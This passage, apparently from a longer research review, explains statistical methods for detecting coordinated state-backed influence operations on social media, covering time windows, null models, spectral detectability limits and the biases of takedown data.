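Rapid sharing can also be mistaken for coordination. *How coordinated link sharing behavior and partisans’ narrative framing fan the spread* examined Facebook posts about a press conference by the group America's Frontline Doctors during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for links shared within 71 seconds flagged a network of 1,390 Facebook accounts. The paper cautions that these connections are not necessarily a sign of explicit coordination, and describes the accounts as highly mobilised communities that follow the news and one another.

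### Campaigns compared with parliaments and academics

Sincere groups might still coordinate differently from an operator's accounts. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, tested this on ten campaigns from Twitter's takedown data and four ordinary communities: members of the US Congress, British members of Parliament, security researchers and a random set of users. They built six networks per day for each campaign and community. Most of the networks connected accounts that did the same thing within a minute of each other, such as using the same hashtag or posting identical text. They then trained a random forest on the size and connectedness of the networks over the previous 60 days.

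The classifier labels a group's activity as a whole, so someone has to identify the group first. The table gives its results for one-week periods of activity.

| Campaigns in the test | Campaigns to ordinary communities | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 to 15 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| New | 5 to 15 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| New | 2 to 18 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

In the last row, nearly three-quarters of the alarms were false. Campaigns were rarer in that test, which lowers precision by itself, and the classifier also had only two campaigns to learn from.

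Vargas and colleagues looked at the ten days the classifier most often got wrong. On three of them, politicians were responding to a shared occasion. Members of Congress were posting about the 2019 State of the Union address or the president's declaration of a national emergency, and British MPs were marking Remembrance Sunday. The other seven days had fairly little activity and no obvious event behind it.

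Vargas and colleagues conclude that coordination is a matter of degree, and that forcing a yes-or-no answer would lead a platform to suspend legitimate users. Their test may understate this risk because none of the four communities consisted of fans or street protesters, who have more reason than academics to post the same thing at the same moment.

### Control accounts and the thirteen states

Comparison with ordinary users can overturn a finding. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* concluded that operations from thirteen states had deliberately worked together, for example Cuba's with Venezuela's and Russia's with Iran's. Its analysis assumes that every interaction between state-backed accounts was coordinated. But an Iranian operator might repost something from a popular Russian persona because it suited their purpose, without either operator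 knowing about the other.

Pantè and colleagues checked whether ordinary accounts that discussed the same topics behaved in the same way. For reposts and replies, they gave each account a score for its interest in another state's operation:

score = (interactions with that operation ÷ all the account's interactions) × (interactions with that operation ÷ the operation's original posts)

Suppose an operation published 100 posts. An account that made ten reposts, four of them from the operation, scores 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016. An account that made 1,000 reposts, including the same four, scores 0.00016. The score is therefore lower for very active accounts that repost almost everyone.

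The team then tested whether scores tended to be higher among operation accounts than among control accounts. They made similar comparisons for five kinds of resemblance, including shared links and similar text. None of the 197 tests was significant. Egypt and the UAE had seemed closely connected to Qatar based only on total interactions between operations. Against the control accounts, the p-values were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if only chance were at work, so these differences were unremarkable.

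This removes the statistical support for the earlier claim, but it doesn't prove that no two states cooperated. The test compares whole sets of accounts, so a dozen cooperating accounts among several thousand would hardly affect its result. Pantè and colleagues acknowledge that choosing control accounts by hashtag can make the comparison too broad or too narrow.

### No time limit suits every operation

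Investigators often try to exclude coincidences by counting only actions that happen close together in time. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) examined how much the result depends on the time window. They built repost networks for 14 operations using windows from ten seconds to a day, then sorted the accounts into groups.

With short windows, groups made up mostly of operation accounts contained very few ordinary users. Such groups appeared in more than 80% of windows, even short ones, for the operations from Egypt and the UAE and from Ghana and Nigeria, but almost never for Armenia's operation and one of Venezuela's. Longer windows revealed slower coordination but also brought in ordinary users who had reposted the same material. In one Chinese dataset, the average number of groups rose from 2.9 with ten-second windows to 576 with one-day windows.

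Letting the windows overlap made little difference, which eases the worry that the method misses related actions when they fall on either side of a boundary. However, the researchers had already merged each window with the next before looking for groups, which may have solved most of that problem.

Panayiotou and colleagues found that how often a group's members reposted the same things was largely unrelated to how many of them belonged to the operation. For an investigator without labels, how tightly connected the groups are is therefore a poor guide to choosing a time window. In the data from Egypt and the UAE, the largest groups in one-minute windows consisted almost entirely of operation accounts, yet their members seldom shared more than one repost within a window.

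### How alike would independent accounts be?

Mannocci and colleagues complain that the field lacks well-defined null models, which are statistical descriptions of how much independent accounts would resemble each other by chance. Two papers from October 2026 propose null models to fill this gap.

Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, start from the fact that busy accounts resemble one another. Two people who each use hundreds of hashtags will both use most of the popular ones. To find out how much similarity this explains, the researchers use the following method for hashtags, links and reposts separately:

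1. List every use of an item, with the account in one column and the item in the other.
2. Shuffle the items. Each account stays as active as before and each item stays as popular, but any arrangement between accounts disappears.
3. Calculate how similar two accounts with the same activity levels are after shuffling, and repeat this 100,000 times. In practice the researchers draw random items from the list, which takes much less computation than reshuffling everything.
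4. Calculate p = (1 + number of random results at least as similar as the real pair) ÷ (1 + 100,000).

If 499 of the random results are at least as similar as the real pair, p is 500 ÷ 100,001, or about 0.005.

For hashtags in the Cuban data, the median similarity between two equally active accounts rose from about 0.2 when each had used hashtags ten times to above 0.9 when each had used them 500 times. Two real pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74, so a fixed cut-off of 0.7 would have flagged both. But the quieter pair had a p-value below 0.01, while the busier pair had one above 0.9 and was less alike than chance would predict.

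A low p-value for one pair is weak evidence when many pairs are tested. Silva and colleagues sampled about 800,000 connected pairs, and fewer than 1% had a p-value below 0.01. Chance alone would produce about 1%, or 8,000 pairs.

#### From pairs to suspicious accounts

To rank accounts, Silva and colleagues combine each pair's p-values from the three signals and then combine those results for all of an account's partners. Of the eight ways they tried of doing this, multiplying the p-values at both stages gave the highest average AUC, about 0.75 over nine operations, but the results varied enormously.

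| Operation dataset | Operation accounts tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 475 of 578 | 1.00 |
| Cuba | 428 of 503 | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 227 of 786 | 0.93 |
| UAE | 2,822 of 3,658 | 0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 173 of 210 | 0.76 |
| China 1 | 124 of 699 | 0.67 |
| Iran 4 | 227 of 2,519 | 0.63 |
| Iran 1 | 313 of 660 | 0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 148 of 209 | 0.34 |

On Iran 6, the method did worse than guessing. Multiplying the p-values may be part of the reason, because it makes accounts with many partners look more suspicious. An account with 100 partners and an unremarkable p-value of 0.5 for each gets a score of about 10⁻³⁰, which looks far more suspicious than a single partner with a p-value of 0.00001. A busy member of a fan community could therefore easily outrank a sockpuppet. Using only each account's most suspicious partner raised the AUC for Iran 6 to 0.56, which fits this explanation, but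 lowered the AUC for the UAE to 0.72.

The null model also does not account for topics, communities or timing, as Silva and colleagues acknowledge, so a shared interest can look like coordination. For example, two supporters of the same small party will use the same hashtags more than the model predicts from their activity and the hashtags' general popularity.

The tests cover only fairly active accounts. To be included, an account had to have used at least ten different items that were each used by ten or more accounts. Across the nine datasets, this filter kept about half of the operation accounts and less than 4% of the ordinary ones. It also discarded any item shared by fewer than ten accounts, so if eight sockpuppets promoted an obscure website that nobody else mentioned, the method would discard the best evidence against them.

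### How large must a hidden group be?

In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) use timing to detect coordination and also try to work out when detection is possible.

They begin with pairs of accounts that have acted on the same item, such as a link. For each item, they measure the average gap between one account's action and the other's next action. They then give the actions random times, repeat this 100 times and count how often the random gaps are at least as short as the real one. This gives a p-value for each item, and a standard formula combines these into one p-value for the pair. The pair's score is:

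score = −ln(*p*) − 1

A p-value of 0.01 gives a score of 3.61, and a p-value of 0.5 gives −0.31. Independent pairs score 0 on average. An operation's signal strength, *μ*, is the average score of pairs within it.

If an investigator scores all *n* accounts against one another, the results fill a table with *n* rows and *n* columns. Suppose *k* of the accounts belong to an operation. Their scores with one another form a block of *k* rows and *k* columns in which the numbers are higher on average. Anyone could see the block if the operation's accounts came first in the table, but they are scattered among the others in an unknown order. Mathematicians have studied this problem for years, and Iannucci and colleagues adapt their results to show that there are three regimes:

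- **Impossible:** the signal is so weak that no test can reliably tell whether a group is there, however much computing power the investigator has.
- **Hard:** an exhaustive search might detect the group, but known fast tests fail. Exhaustive searches are hopeless in practice, as there are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose 100 accounts from 10,000.
- **Easy:** a fast test detects the group.

The boundary between "hard" and "easy" is less firm than the names suggest. For small groups, "hard" means only that the paper's two fast tests fail, so a better method might succeed.

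One of the two tests simply adds up every score in the table, which works best for large groups. The other is the spectral test, which uses the table's largest eigenvalue, a number that is high when some set of accounts all have high scores with one another. For *n* independent accounts it is about 2√*n*, or 200 if there are 10,000. A hidden group contributes *μ*(*k* − 1), and the test can detect it only if this contribution exceeds √*n*. The boundary is therefore:

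signal needed = √*n* ÷ (*k* − 1)

If 100 of the 10,000 accounts are coordinated with a signal of 2, they contribute 2 × 99 = 198, which raises the largest eigenvalue from about 200 to about 249. With a signal of 1, they contribute only 99, and the largest eigenvalue stays at about 200, the same as with no coordinated group.

#### Splitting an operation over four platforms

The same formula shows what an operator could gain by spreading accounts across platforms. Suppose an operator with 100 accounts can put them all on one platform with 10,000 accounts, or put 25 on each of four platforms of that size. The table applies the formula to these invented numbers of accounts, under the paper's assumptions. It assumes that the scores are independent, the signal is equally strong throughout the group and every pair of accounts can be compared, including pairs on different platforms.

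| Where the investigator looks | Accounts searched | Operation accounts | Impossible below | Easy above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One platform with the whole operation | 10,000 | 100 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| One of four platforms | 10,000 | 25 | 0.71 | 4.17 |
| All four platforms together | 40,000 | 100 | 0.35 | 2.02 |

Splitting the operation's 100 accounts into four separate groups of 25 raises the signal needed for easy detection about fourfold, from 1.01 to 4.17. The four groups contain only 1,200 pairs in total, compared with 4,950 in the undivided operation, so each pair has to be much more suspicious. At a signal of 1.01, half the operation's pairs would have a p-value above 0.25, so most would look unremarkable individually. At 4.17, half would have a p-value below 0.03.

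Pooling the data recovers the missing pairs and roughly halves the signal needed, from 4.17 to 2.02. That is still above the original 1.01 because the investigator has to search four times as many accounts. The operator therefore keeps some of the benefit of dispersal even if all four companies share all their data.

Many pairs of accounts on different platforms can't be compared on measures such as reposts. If no comparisons between platforms were possible, pooling the four datasets would leave the spectral boundary at 4.17, because each group of 25 would still be separate. Pooling helps only to the extent that the accounts share something that exists on several platforms, such as links, hashtags or copied text.

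### Adding more kinds of evidence

An investigator can also lower the boundary by comparing the same accounts in more modalities, which could reveal an operation too faint to detect in any one of them. If a group coordinates equally strongly in *M* modalities and the scores in each are independent, adding a pair's scores together multiplies the signal by *M* but the random variation only by √*M*. The signal needed in each modality therefore falls to 1/√*M* of its previous level. In the example with 100 accounts on one platform, four modalities would halve it from 1.01 to about 0.51.

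Iannucci and colleagues tested this on the 26 benchmark operations with seven modalities, including hashtags, mentions, replies and reposts. In theory, the boundary should have fallen by a factor of about 2.6, but the real gain was smaller. The average pair had acted on the same item in only 1.34 of the seven modalities, so there was usually little to combine. Different members of an operation also used different modalities, and combining the scores averaged the strongest signal with weaker ones.

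When the researchers pooled the p-values from all the modalities, most operations fell in the easy regime, but every one of them was already easy in at least one single modality. Members were also harder to find in the pooled data. A search program that knew how many accounts to look for had a median F1 between 0.02 and 0.19 on the pooled scores, compared with 0.37 to 0.69 in easy single modalities. The comparison is a little unfair, because the pooled search had to find nearly the whole operation in a larger population. Still, it supports the argument for keeping modalities in separate layers, which Iannucci and colleagues made in the earlier benchmark.

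### Four definitions of chance

Every result so far depends on what the null model treats as chance. If two accounts share a news story within a minute of its publication, one null model may treat this as suspicious and another as the normal response to breaking news. Iannucci and colleagues compared four models, which differ in how they assign random times to actions:

- **Whole period:** any time between the first and last actions in that modality.
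- **Account's lifetime:** any time between that account's first and last actions.
- **Account's habits:** the same date as the real action, but at an hour when the account is usually active on that day of the week.
- **Item's popularity:** one of the times at which any account acted on that item.

They applied each model to 199 networks, most of which covered one operation and one modality.

| Null model | Typical score, ordinary pairs | Average score, operation pairs | Networks in the easy regime | Median F1 of spectral method |
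|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 0.055 | 3.43 | 84% | 0.36 |
| Account's lifetime | 0.021 | 2.57 | 81% | 0.40 |
| Account's habits | 0.005 | 0.73 | 54% | 0.24 |
| Item's popularity | −0.002 | 0.37 | 36% | 0.18 |

A good null model should give ordinary pairs of accounts an average score of zero. The last two models come closest, but they also remove most of the operation's signal. If sockpuppets create a sudden burst of interest in a link, the popularity model counts the burst as background, so the accounts that took part don't stand out. A model that doesn't account for daily routines makes the opposite error and will score two night-shift workers as suspiciously synchronised.

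The popularity model also has a problem with the many links and posts in the benchmark that have only two users. If each user acted once, the model has only their two real times to choose from, so a random gap can never be longer than the real one. The p-value is then always 1, even if the two accounts posted a second apart.

The choice of model would greatly affect whether the split operation in the example could be detected. With a signal of 2.57, the average under the lifetime model, the operation would be easy to detect in the pooled data but hard to detect on each platform separately. With a signal of 0.73, the average under the habits model, it would be hard to detect even if all 100 accounts were on one platform. None of the four models accounts for both people's habits and an item's popularity, and the researchers warn that a model that did might hide still more of the real coordination.

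#### Did the theory predict what the methods found?

The regimes were a good guide to where detection would fail. In the hard and impossible regimes, the spectral method's median F1 was at most 0.04 under any null model. In the easy regime it was between 0.39 and 0.48, although the method still found only about a third of the operation's accounts. "Easy" refers to detecting that a group exists, and listing its members is at least as difficult. The theory was a poorer guide to networks with no measured signal. The method's median F1 was 0.23 in the 100 networks where no signal was measured under the popularity model, counting only the operation accounts present in each network.

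The spectral method reached a median F1 of 0.62 when used with the lifetime model on reposts of the same post. The best of the 20 methods in the earlier benchmark had a median of 0.39. Both figures depend on information an investigator wouldn't have. The spectral method used the number of operation accounts in each network, and the earlier figure came from whichever group best matched the labels.

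An investigator also couldn't tell which regime a new operation was in, because Iannucci and colleagues measured each signal from accounts already known to belong to the operation. The boundaries are more useful for judging a search that finds nothing. If the spectral test finds no group among 10,000 accounts, the investigator has some reason to rule out a group of 100 accounts with a signal of 2, but not a group of 25 with the same signal.

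### Why a dense cluster is not an operation

Every network has a densest part, so a program that searches for a dense cluster will always return one. A common safeguard is to shuffle the scores among the pairs of accounts many times and check whether the real cluster is denser than those in the shuffled data. A denser real cluster rules out one kind of coincidence, but it doesn't show that the cluster is an operation.

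Ten networks fell in the impossible regime under the lifetime model. The spectral method passed the shuffling test in all ten, so the clusters it found were real. But the accounts it picked never included more of the operation's members than a random selection might have.

The pooled data gave similar results, with operation accounts making up a median of 4% to 22% of the group that the spectral method picked, depending on the null model. The group's synchronisation signal was 1.5 to 3.8 times as strong as the operation's. The most tightly coordinated groups in data about known operations therefore consisted mostly of accounts labelled as ordinary.

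Iannucci and colleagues don't identify these groups. Some could be fans or newsrooms, like the media network whose Facebook pages an earlier search had flagged for copying text. Others could be undiscovered operations or the unlabelled spammers that Seckin and colleagues warn about. Telling them apart requires evidence of deception, such as stolen photographs, which density measures don't provide.

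### What the labels leave out

Surprisingly, the two crudest null models recovered the operations best. Neither accounts for people's daily schedules or their reactions to news, so both should perform poorly if operators time their posts as ordinary users do. Iannucci and colleagues infer that the labelled accounts weren't hiding their activity in ordinary posting patterns. They suggest two reasons, both of which may be true.

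The platform may have caught mainly the operations that were easy to catch. If its staff look for accounts that act in unison, those are the accounts they will remove, and researchers' detectors will do well at finding accounts of this kind. An operation that evades detection by staggering its posts never enters the takedown data, and its accounts could even end up among the controls.

The other reason is how Seckin and colleagues had to collect the control accounts. Across the 26 operations, the controls' posts covered a median of only 44% of the dates on which the operation was active, and any one control account usually covered far fewer. This particularly distorts the lifetime model. If two accounts each have a three-year record, the chance that two random times fall within ten minutes of each other is about 1 in 79,000. If the data includes only one day of each account's posts, the chance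 is about 1 in 72. Sharing a link ten minutes apart therefore looks far more suspicious between operation accounts with full histories than between control accounts with partial ones.

Solving either problem requires different data, not just a better statistical test. To reduce the first, researchers would need operations that investigators had uncovered by some means other than the accounts' public behaviour. RT's bot farm is a promising example, because investigators linked its accounts through their email domains, whether or not the accounts posted in step. Equally complete histories for both kinds of account would remove the second problem.
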